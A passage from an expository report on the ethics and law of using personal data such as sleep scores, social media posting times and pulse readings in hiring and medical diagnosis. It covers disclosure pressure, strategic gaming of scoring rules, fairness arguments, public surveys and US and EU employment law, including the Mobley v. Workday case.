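| Scores still silent | Employer's estimate for them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
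| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, the employer knows everyone's score, even if they said nothing. Compared with nobody disclosing, applicants with a 5 gain two points, those with a 4 gain one, those with a 3 gain nothing, those with a 2 lose one, and those with a 1 lose two. Three fifths of the applicants have therefore lost their privacy and either gained nothing or lost points, although the employer never forced anyone to share.

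Peppet describes a student who learned that another woman was telling potential employers she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt pressure to say something similar, in case employers took her silence to mean she planned to get pregnant. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in a Mexican city openly described the same kind of pressure: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

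Arguably, applicants with low scores were benefiting unfairly from the employer's ignorance. This argument is more convincing for a dangerous driver who wants cheap insurance than for a poor sleeper who wants a sales job. If sleep scores don't predict sales, the employer has ranked some applicants higher and others lower for no reason.

The argument also requires everyone to know which scores are good, so it applies less well to Iakovlev and Liang's disclosure game, where people don't know what the facts mean.

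### What stops the unraveling

Disclosure may carry a burden, such as a fee, the trouble of wearing a watch or a dislike of being watched. If the burden is equivalent to losing 1.2 points, applicants who score 5 still disclose, and then those who score 4 do. The employer then treats silent applicants as a 2. Someone who scores 3 would be left with 1.8 if she disclosed, so she stays silent, as do those below her. But these burdens shrink as technology improves. An applicant who already wears a watch could share her record with a few taps.

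Unraveling can also stop if some people have no data and can't prove it. Suppose half of the applicants at each score don't own a watch. Watch owners with scores of 3 or more disclose, while those with a 1 or 2 stay silent, and the employer can't tell them from people without watches. The employer's estimate for silent applicants is then about 2.6. This helps the poor sleepers but hurts people without watches, whose true average is 3. If only 10% lack a watch, watch owners with a 2 disclose as well, and the estimate falls to about 1.7. People without watches therefore look worse as more of the other applicants buy one, through no fault of their own.

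Evaluators don't always assume the worst about people who withhold information. Peppet cites a study of American salad dressings from before nutrition labels were compulsory. Low-fat dressings consistently had labels and fattier ones didn't, but shoppers couldn't tell how much fat an unlabelled bottle contained, so very fatty dressings could pass for moderately fatty ones. An insurer with statisticians is less likely to make that mistake.

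Social norms can also limit the pressure to disclose. Hundreds of American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit scores from the SAT, an entrance test. In a study that Peppet describes, applicants with the highest scores submitted them, but many in the middle did not. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores, and the researchers suggested that they might regard the test as unfair. Unraveling can therefore be incomplete in practice, but a college that assumed the worst about missing scores would have penalised any applicants who withheld them because they thought the test unfair.

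Peppet expects these limits to offer little protection overall. That may be too pessimistic for facts most people would find odd to volunteer, such as a sleep score in an application for an office job. His view seems more realistic for insurance, where drivers already accept monitoring in return for a discount.

Consent has another gap, because data about one person can expose others who resemble them. Kosinski and colleagues needed volunteers' consent to learn which Likes go with which traits. But anyone with the resulting model and access to a stranger's Likes could guess the same traits, even if the stranger had refused to take part. Using volunteers' data to make predictions about others can also help patients, since a heart model built on data from volunteers' watches may help someone who never joined the study.

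### How people respond to being scored

Once an employer scores an input, people have a reason to change it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the basic version, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the evaluator announces a rule, people change their behaviour in response, which takes some effort or money, and the evaluator then scores the changed behaviour.

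Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a simple form of this model. Suppose a rule adds β points for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard it is for them to change. They choose *d* to make

β*d* − ½*cd*²

as large as possible, which gives *d* = β/*c*. People change more if the reward is large or the change is easy.

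If *c* is the same for everyone, all applicants change their behaviour by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The employer still learns what it wanted to know, but the applicants have wasted some effort. The prediction gets worse when *c* varies. Suppose a firm awards one point per weekly post about work. One applicant normally writes six posts and has *c* = 1, so she adds one and scores seven. Another normally writes four but has *c* = 0.2, perhaps because a chatbot can write the extra posts for him. He adds five and overtakes her with nine.

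Applicants who find it hard to change their behaviour can lose out again when the firm adjusts its rule. Suppose good salespeople naturally write at least 10 work posts a month, unsuitable ones write fewer, and every applicant would spend up to six hours to get an interview. An extra post takes people in one group an hour and people in the other three hours, because they have to write between shifts. The first group can add six posts, and the second only two. With a cut-off of 10, the firm interviews many unsuitable people from the first group, so it raises the cut-off to 16. In that group, the new cut-off perfectly separates good applicants from unsuitable ones, though some good applicants must now spend six hours writing extra posts. But in the second group, good applicants who naturally write 10 to 13 posts no longer get an interview. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues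 (2019) as one extension of the theory to such inequalities.

Gaming doesn't always make predictions worse. If the people who find it easiest to gain followers are also the most persuasive, a firm hiring salespeople may learn which applicants are persuasive by seeing who gains followers.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their model in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets small loans. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, such as how many texts they sent, so that the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They estimated that changing the number of calls a person made was about 14 times as hard as changing the number of texts they sent. People at the 90th percentile for ability to change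 their behaviour found it twice as easy as people at the 10th.

In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The standard rule for income rewarded people for making calls and receiving texts, and deducted money for sending texts. Participants who didn't know the rules often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. When the researchers disclosed the standard rules, the prediction error rose by 23%. They also disclosed rules that anticipated gaming, partly by putting less weight on behaviours that were easy to change. The error was then only 9.3% higher than with the undisclosed standard rules.

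These estimates have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the true increases could be much larger or smaller. The predictions were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment is good evidence that people will game a rule they understand, even for a few dollars, but it doesn't show how much accuracy an employer would lose if applicants did the same to get a job.

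Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence. Björkegren and colleagues relay a report that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in one day. Applicants to a large employer could similarly compare results to work out its rule. Secrecy also prevents an honest applicant from finding out why the firm rejected her.

An evaluator might estimate how hard it is for people to game a rule more cheaply than with an experiment, by asking them how they would respond to a reward. According to calculations in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), rules based on these survey answers would achieve most of the improvement that the experiment made possible for income, but none of it for intelligence.

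### Gaming and real improvement

Some people respond to a score by improving what it is meant to measure rather than by tricking it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, exclude cases like a student who studies to raise a test score and learns the subject as a result. Peppet quotes a driver whose insurer monitors his speed and braking: "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior." If he really drives more safely, the monitoring has done some good.

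An applicant with a poor sleep score could raise it by having a relative who sleeps well wear her watch, which would benefit only her. She could also sleep more, which would probably be good for her but would benefit the firm only if sleep makes people better at the job. If the score predicts sales only because people with settled home lives tend to both sleep well and sell well, sleeping more would raise her score without raising her sales. An applicant with a newborn baby could not raise their score this way, even if they were good at selling software.

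In medicine, the goal is often to change the behaviour being recorded. A doctor who sees that the man with palpitations sleeps five hours a night may want him to sleep seven, and the man has no reason to fake the record. If his insurer used the same record to set his premium, he would have a reason to fake it, and his doctor might then be working from false data.

### Self-censorship and applicants' reactions

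People who expect others to judge what they say may say less. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) describes this chilling effect and gives the extreme case of East Germany, whose secret police had about 90,000 full-time officers and 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million. An employer can't imprison anyone, so social media screening should have a much milder effect.

Researchers have measured milder forms of changed behaviour. Das and Kramer (2013) followed 3.9 million Facebook users for 17 days and found that 71% started at least one post or comment that they didn't publish, though some may have held back for trivial reasons. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. This is closer to a chilling effect, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and harmless, but public interest in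 those subjects may also have changed for other reasons.

Neither study measured fear of employers. But if people hide illness or grief because a recruiter might be reading, they may lose the support of friends or of others with the same condition.

The evidence on how applicants feel about screening is more direct. Stoughton, Thompson and Meade (2015) found in two studies that people felt their privacy had been invaded when they learned an employer had screened their social media. That feeling made the employer less attractive to them, and the second study also linked it to a greater willingness to sue. Cook and colleagues (2020) found that job seekers objected less to employers looking at LinkedIn than at Facebook. This fits Nissenbaum's test, because people write on LinkedIn partly for employers.

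People who dislike a firm for screening applicants may still apply because they need the money. Their reaction also depends on finding out about the screening, so an employer can avoid resentment by screening secretly, even though this is no less intrusive.

### Three ways to protect people

The first is to make sharing voluntary. Peppet points out that the files data companies compile are often wrong or about somebody else, and that people can correct them by supplying verified facts. Voluntary sharing works well between the man and his doctor, because he still gets treatment if he keeps his watch data to himself, but it works badly when an evaluator ranks people and treats withheld data as a bad sign.

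Another approach is to process the data on the device. The man's watch could analyse his pulse and send his doctor only the times when the rhythm looked irregular. The clinic would have no full recording from which someone could guess whether he has a job or takes antidepressants. This reduces what others can infer, but it doesn't remove the pressure to disclose. An employer could ask applicants for the watch's one-line summary, and those with the best summaries would still be the first to send theirs.

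The third is to limit the purposes for which others may use the data. Peppet compares rules against asking for a fact, disclosing it and using it. A ban on asking does little, because applicants with good news will volunteer it. A ban on disclosing would mean policing what people write on their own résumés. A ban on using the fact removes the incentive to disclose it. If the employer can't take sleep scores into account, an applicant gains nothing by revealing a 5 and loses nothing by withholding a 1. American law on genetic information already works this way for health insurers.

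Peppet accepts that such a ban is paternalistic towards people who would have gained by sharing. It is also hard to enforce, because a recruiter who has read that an applicant is pregnant can't forget it. A firm that wants to comply should have somebody else remove such facts before the recruiter opens the file.

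## Whether predictive power is enough to justify using a fact about a person

A firm that removes pregnancy and religion from an applicant's file still has to decide which remaining facts it may fairly use. Using a fact might be wrong even if it predicts the outcome accurately, works equally well for every group, and the firm obtained it lawfully.

Late-night posting and resting heart rate are useful examples for testing whether predictive power is enough. In hiring, suppose a firm has shown that 50% of applicants who often post on social media after midnight would succeed in its sales job, compared with 60% of other applicants. In diagnosis, an overactive thyroid can cause a fast heartbeat and palpitations, so a doctor might order a thyroid blood test if a patient's watch records a high overnight pulse.

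### The case for using accurate information

Refusing to use accurate information also harms people. If the doctor ignored the pulse, the man might go months without treatment for an illness that a cheap blood test would find. An applicant who never went to university may have little besides unusual data to show that she would be good at the job. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, is wary of such data but doesn't want lenders to stop using it to reach people who have been unable to get credit.

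The alternative to software is often a person with poor judgement. Recruiters marked students down for profanity on Facebook without evidence that it mattered at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Albright's finding that American judges were more likely to overrule a risk score's bail recommendation by demanding cash bail when the defendant was Black. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) opposes most decisions based on predictions about individuals, but it also describes human judgement as noisy, costly and biased.

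This argument is a weaker reason to use late-night posting in hiring than it seems. A firm that distrusts its recruiters' hunches can use a work sample instead, without finding out when anyone posts. The doctor also has a better test than the pulse, a blood test, but she can't run every blood test on every patient, and the pulse helps her decide who needs this one.

### A connection that nobody can explain

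Some predictive inputs seem absurd. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, mentions Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain number and letter combinations, such as 4A, and lenders that consider how fast a borrower scrolls through a website.

One worry is that such patterns are accidents. That would be overfitting, though, and late-night posting is accurate by assumption.

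A mock sales call appears to measure what the employer cares about. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) call this face validity in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, and they would reject a measure that lacked it. This requirement makes sense for a measure of sales ability, but a firm can use posting times to predict success without claiming that they measure ability.

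According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary criterion isn't a moral problem in itself but can become one if it shuts people out of many opportunities. Suppose ten firms each reject 40% of applicants for unrelated reasons. Someone who applies to all ten has about a one in 10,000 chance of being rejected by every firm. If all ten firms instead buy software that rejects people who post on social media late at night, anyone who does so will be rejected by all ten.

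Doctors everywhere use the pulse too, but a patient with a normal pulse who still feels ill can ask for the blood test anyway.

### Whether accuracy needs a causal explanation

Doctors often use signs they cannot fully explain. They have known since antiquity that swollen, rounded fingertips can be a sign of lung disease, and researchers still debate the mechanism. A sign also does not have to cause the illness. A fast pulse can be a sign of an overactive thyroid, but it is the thyroid that speeds up the pulse. A rule that inputs must cause the outcome would therefore exclude much of diagnosis.

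Causes matter when someone acts on a prediction. Wang and colleagues describe software that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. They did better because hospitals often put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. The prediction was accurate under that policy, but a hospital that gave asthma patients less care because of it would have taken away the treatment that helped them do well.

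A sign that accurately predicts illness can also be the wrong thing to treat. A fast resting pulse predicts heart trouble, but in the SIGNIFY trial (2014), a drug that slowed the heart did not reduce heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths among people with stable coronary disease.

If a firm finds that people who post on social media late at night sell less, it needs to know why before it can decide what to do. A later start might solve the problem if they are tired, but not if they dislike talking to customers. A firm that rejects them all without finding out why loses people it could easily have helped.

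Proven accuracy seems enough when an input only prompts a further check and somebody tracks the results, as a clinic can with a patient's pulse. An employer has more need of an explanation for why an input predicts performance, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. It might not notice if the correlation stopped holding, and an explanation would give it some idea of when to expect that.

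### Facts outside a person's control

Many people think it unfair to lose out because of something they didn't choose. Wachter argues that decisions about goods such as jobs and loans should depend only on characteristics within a person's control, with exceptions for genuine job requirements.

An applicant who doesn't know that late-night posting counts can do nothing about it, even though anyone can schedule a post for the morning. In practice, it is as fixed as her age. Wachter calls this artificial immutability. It can arise when criteria are secret or when they change too often for anyone to plan around them.

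If the firm published its rule about late-night posting, applicants could control how it affected them, but posting times would no longer be useful for prediction because applicants would all schedule their posts during the day. The firm can therefore use late-night posting only as long as applicants don't know about it. A work sample doesn't have this problem, because practising sales calls makes people better at them.

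The best reply is that employers rightly value many things people don't choose. An orchestra may turn down a violinist who has practised for years but lacks talent. A criterion therefore isn't wrong just because people can't control it, and Wachter concedes this by making an exception for job requirements. But that exception covers the violinist's playing because playing is the job, and it doesn't cover posting at midnight when the job is selling software.

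Whether people can control a fact about themselves matters much less in diagnosis than in hiring. A patient can't change his age or his genes, but he would be alarmed if his doctor ignored them for that reason. The doctor isn't rewarding or blaming him for his pulse, and it is more useful to her because he can't easily fake it.

### Groups that the law does not recognise

People who post late at night are an example of what Wachter calls an algorithmic group. Her other examples include dog owners, video gamers, single parents, and unnamed groups such as people who move a mouse in a certain way. Discrimination law usually doesn't protect such a group unless it overlaps with a protected one, such as a sex or an ethnic group.

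Wachter accepts that these groups don't fit the usual reasons for protection. People who post late at night have no history of oppression, and software doesn't regard them as inferior. She argues that the harm is still the same, because people lose access to jobs, loans and housing, and therefore some control over their lives. To prevent this, she proposes that criteria be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable.

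One difficulty is that every criterion creates a group, including the people a firm rejects for failing a mock sales call. Wachter's four requirements can explain how this test differs from judging applicants by their late-night posting. The firm can announce the call in advance and use the same one every year. Late-night posting isn't a transparent criterion, although it may be a coherent one, because Wachter accepts either a proven or an intuitive connection to the decision.

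Her argument therefore supports public criteria more convincingly than it supports treating late-night posters like a protected group. She also goes too far in claiming that AI makes her four requirements effectively impossible to meet. A short, published scoring formula could meet all of them. The doctor's use of the pulse could too, and the doctor can explain it to the man in a sentence.

### Adding to an earlier injustice

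Accurate data can record the effects of injustice. In one of Hellman's examples, Aliyah lacks skills because her school was unfairly underfunded, and an employer turns her down for that reason. In another, Amy's partner abused her, and a life insurer charges her more because abused women are more likely to die. The abuse then costs her money as well as injuring her.

Hellman says a decision compounds an injustice if it uses the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason and makes the harm worse. This counts against the decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. In hiring, she accepts that the objection to compounding injustice may help only candidates who are slightly less qualified than their competitors.

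Suppose an applicant posts after midnight because racial discrimination kept her out of better jobs and she now works evenings. Rejecting her for posting late would extend the harm of that discrimination. Hellman cites evidence that the stress of discrimination damages health, so the man's pulse might also reflect injustice. But a doctor who uses his pulse to find and treat an illness reduces the harm, so the objection doesn't apply to the doctor. It would apply to a life insurer that raised his premium because of his pulse.

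Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. In one of his examples, a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows that he is prone to violence, which it would not have shown if he hadn't been abused as a child. But the state would care about the trait whatever its cause, so it isn't using the abuse against him. Eidelson thinks the state owes him what it owes anyone equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

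We can test this with a second applicant, who posts after midnight because she spends her evenings caring for a mother with dementia. She has the same prospects as the first and is just as badly off. Hellman's principle gives the firm an extra reason to hire the first applicant, because somebody wronged her. Eidelson's view seems more plausible here, since it is hard to see why the carer's claim should be weaker just because her troubles were nobody's fault. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. If they should, the two applicants would have similar claims, but the principle would no longer be specifically about injustice.

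Eidelson is more concerned about what happens when opportunities are closely correlated with race or sex. Employers then expect less of the disadvantaged group, its members have less reason to invest in skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. This would be a reason to depart from hiring strictly on merit even if an employer could foresee exactly who would perform best.

Eidelson's argument covers some cases that Hellman's doesn't, such as needless height requirements that exclude women, whose average height isn't the result of an injustice. But it depends on consequences, and relaxing a bank's lending rules might worsen inequality if many disadvantaged borrowers then went bankrupt. And if late-night posting were equally common in every race and sex, the argument would give the firm no reason to ignore it, even for the applicant whom discrimination pushed into evening work.

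### Treating people as individuals

Someone who posts late at night might complain that the firm judged her by what other late-night posters did. This can't be an objection to all use of statistics, because a work sample also relies on the generalisation that people who do well on it tend to do well in the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several weaker versions of the objection. Some philosophers want evaluators to use more detailed information about each person, and Eidelson has argued elsewhere that evaluators should consider how someone's own choices set them apart from their group.

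Suppose the work sample from the website example has the same pass rates for late-night posters and everyone else: 75% for people who would succeed and 25% for those who would fail.

| | Chance of success before the work sample | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night posters | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 82% | 33% |

Posting times still help the firm predict who will succeed after it has seen the work sample, but much less than the sample does. A late-night poster who passes is a far better prospect than an applicant who doesn't post late at night and fails. If the firm rejected 100 late-night posters before giving them the sample, it would turn away 50 people who would have passed, and about 37 of those would have succeeded.

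The objection is therefore strong when the firm uses late-night posting as an early filter. It is weaker when the firm uses it to choose between two people who have both passed, although even then the firm could ask them about their sales experience instead. The doctor also starts from a generalisation about people with a fast pulse, but she uses it to order a test of this man's own blood.

Treating people as individuals isn't always fairer than treating everyone the same. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and many people would object if airports screened only some passengers.

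### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight systems, including HireVue's hiring software and Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care. In each one, they found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws on their list. They conclude that people should regard such systems as illegitimate unless the developers can justify them.

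Some of the seven problems, such as a badly chosen target, can't apply to inputs that are accurate by assumption, but others can. Applicants still need an explanation and a way to correct mistakes, and providing these uses up some of the money that automation was meant to save. Wang and colleagues also point out that a firm that selects the applicants predicted to sell the most may hire people who are rude to customers and colleagues, which could reduce its total sales.

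The thyroid test falls outside their definition. The man either has an overactive thyroid now or doesn't, and the blood test can usually show which, but no test can show whether an applicant will sell well next year.

They would also demand less justification from a private employer than from a court, because applicants can usually try other firms and a rejection denies them an opportunity rather than imposing a burden, as detention does. But they say that companies whose decisions have serious consequences take on some of the power of governments, so a vendor that screened applicants for most firms in an industry should face a higher standard.

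One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Suppose our firm has 20 jobs, and half of the people who passed its work sample are late-night posters. If it hired only from the other half, about 16.4 of its recruits would succeed on average, compared with about 15.7 if it held a lottery among everyone who passed. Excluding late-night posters would therefore add less than one success per 20 hires, which is a small gain from a criterion that the firm has to keep secret.

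Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense here because the firm can easily do without the input. It would make less sense for a medical prediction that had no good substitute, because patients would go undiagnosed while the developers prepared their case. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

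### What the public thinks

People don't regard predictive accuracy as enough to justify using a fact about a person. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2021) surveyed Americans about the data that car insurers and lenders might use. Respondents drew sharp moral distinctions between kinds of data even when told that all of it predicted claims or defaults. They cared whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome and whether it grouped together people who were morally different.

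Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied the reasons behind such judgements. In surveys of 576 people, they asked about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, an American criminal-risk tool, uses to inform bail decisions. Most respondents considered half of them unfair. The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain this:

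- whether anyone can assess the information reliably
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle
- whether using it leads to unequal results between groups
- whether membership of a sensitive group causes it

People gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers, more often than any other property. A person's ratings of the eight properties predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether that person would call an input fair. The two properties closest to discrimination, unequal results and sensitive group membership, did not contribute significantly to those predictions.

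Respondents disagreed mostly about facts, such as whether having friends with criminal records makes someone reoffend. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accounted for those beliefs, they found that respondents weighed the properties in much the same way. Better evidence might therefore resolve some disputes about fairness.

These results concern bail decisions, and people may judge hiring and medicine differently. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) mentions a study that extended the questions to six settings, including hospital resources and insurance rates, but not job applications. Late-night posting would probably do badly on relevance and privacy, two of the eight properties. Resting heart rate would do well on relevance and reliability, but badly on whether the person chose it and whether it causes the outcome. Most patients would presumably still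 want their doctor to use it, which suggests that the criteria for bail don't fully apply to medicine.

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex whose residents are mainly retirees. Each had to decide whether to adopt either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people, and could ask questions first. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The group is too small to show how common either attitude is, but their answers suggest that a worried applicant may care more about why a firm wants a score than about how the score works.

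Explaining an algorithm doesn't always persuade people that it is fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which people considered an algorithm less fair once an explanation helped them understand its uneven results. That change may mean the explanation succeeded in informing them.

Surveys can show an employer which practices applicants will resent, which need explaining, and which uses of data break people's expectations. That last point matters for deciding whether people would have agreed to a use. But surveys can't show whether late-night posting predicts sales, and a majority can be wrong about which facts are relevant. Before doctors linked rounded fingertips to lung disease, for example, most people might have thought them irrelevant to a medical evaluation. A majority also can't settle what a firm owes to the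 few people its rule excludes, since most respondents will never lose a job because of that rule.

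## What the law allows employers and clinicians to use

An American employer usually doesn't have to show that a fact predicts anything before using it. A private firm can reject applicants for posting on social media after midnight, even if its reasons are weak, unless the rejection breaks a more specific rule. France's labour code lets employers ask applicants only for information with a direct and necessary link to the job or to the applicants' professional abilities.

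### Inputs that employers may not use

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), employers can't ask disability-related questions or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. The EEOC's 1995 guidance says an employer may have applicants run in a fitness test, but measuring their heart rate or blood pressure makes the test medical. Demanding six months of watch data from the sales applicant would very likely break the same rule because the data includes her pulse, though a step count alone is harder to classify.

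After making a job offer, an employer can require a medical examination if it requires one of everyone entering that kind of job. An applicant who loses the offer after the examination has a much better idea why than one rejected before an offer. If the employer withdraws the offer because of a disability, its reason must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The ADA offers less protection to someone who merely sleeps badly, because poor sleep often isn't a disability. The firm can't demand her pulse record, but it may be free to prefer applicants who volunteer good sleep scores. The law therefore leaves room for the unraveling that Peppet describes.

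The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from using genetic information and, with some exceptions, from seeking it. The term includes family medical history, so it covers an applicant's post about their mother's breast cancer. A recruiter who comes across the post by accident hasn't necessarily broken the law, but one who searches for such posts has, and neither may use what they find. An ordinary pulse reading isn't genetic information. The law also restricts health insurers but not life insurers, who could charge more because of a customer's genes unless state law forbids it.

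For social media, more than 20 states bar employers from demanding applicants' passwords. These laws generally leave public posts alone.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. It has also banned AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the input. A firm that prefers short commutes could therefore still violate the law if it uses distance to predict tenure rather than race, or if it switches from ZIP codes to travel times.

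The EU's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It would stop a firm from scoring how cheerful a sales applicant sounds in a recorded interview, but not how cheerful her written posts are. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban doesn't prevent a haulage company from checking whether a driver is falling asleep.

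The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further, but applies only to platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Their automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work. They also may not use personal data to infer health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or union membership, or to predict whether someone will join a union. These limits apply from the start of recruitment. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

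The ban on inferring sensitive traits is broader than a ban on particular inputs because it applies whether the software guessed someone's religion from a post or a shopping list. But an inspector would have to find the inference inside the software, and a model can use a person's religion without ever labeling it. The ban also leaves out office workers, though it protects couriers.

### Having to show that a fact is relevant

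Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, and the data must be relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. In a 2017 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party advised that employers shouldn't assume they may use a social media profile just because it is public. It said they should consider whether the profile is professional or private, and collect only what is necessary and relevant to the job. This would usually rule out the sales applicant's holiday photographs, though perhaps not her LinkedIn page.

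EU law gives extra protection to data on health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveals such facts indirectly, such as a partner's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because European regulators doubt that people who need a job can freely refuse.

Finland's law on privacy at work explicitly limits employers to data directly necessary for the employment relationship, and an applicant's consent doesn't create an exception. An employer therefore can't use an excellent sleep score that an applicant volunteers, unless it is directly necessary for the job. This should prevent unraveling, in which applicants with good scores disclose them and employers assume that those who stay silent have bad ones.

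These rules are weak because data can count as "relevant" and "necessary" without a validation study. A manager may sincerely think that Facebook posts reveal dependability, even though recruiters' ratings of them failed to predict performance. Relevant data can also produce unequal results, since even a job-related test can have adverse impact.

The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and sets stricter duties for it. Vendors will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system, and anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in medical devices that need outside review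 will apply from August 2, 2028. The ban on emotion recognition already applies.

### Rules about outcomes

In American law, disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind adverse impact, concerns the results of an employment practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

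The firm in the website example would probably lose, because the website predicts nothing within either group and the firm could use a work sample instead. Disparate impact law therefore covers proxies that no rule specifically bans, but not a useless input whose harm is spread evenly across protected groups.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact charges. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the Justice Department argued in a memo of June 9, 2026 that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines conflict with Title VII. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states replied that the doctrine remains lawful and enforceable.

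Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither the order nor the memo can repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But an individual rarely has the money or the data to test an employer's software, which is why the loss of a federal investigator matters.

Some states have moved the other way. California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025 and define a proxy as something closely correlated with a protected trait. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

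Colorado has retreated from its 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, the AI company xAI challenged the law in court and the Justice Department joined the case, the department's first intervention in a case about a state AI law. A judge suspended enforcement in April 2026. Colorado then replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and relies more on notice and correction.

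### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of how disparate impact law applies to hiring software is a case against Workday, whose products help employers manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used Workday's software. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that four other people over 40 alleged a similar pattern of rejections across hundreds of applications.

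In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin cited the number and timing of Mobley's rejections, including some that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application. She ruled that these facts, together with the alleged bias in Workday's training data, made it plausible that software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

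Plausibility is a low standard, and a long run of rejections is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. An applicant with a 2% chance of an offer from each application would have about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, even if every employer were fair. The speed of the replies is better evidence that software was involved, but it doesn't show that the software was biased.

The same ruling let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Seyfarth observed that this could widen vendors' liability under federal discrimination law, which matters because a vendor's model can affect applicants at thousands of firms. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court limited this liability to what Workday's own AI does. An employer is responsible for any rule it sets itself, such as requiring a degree.

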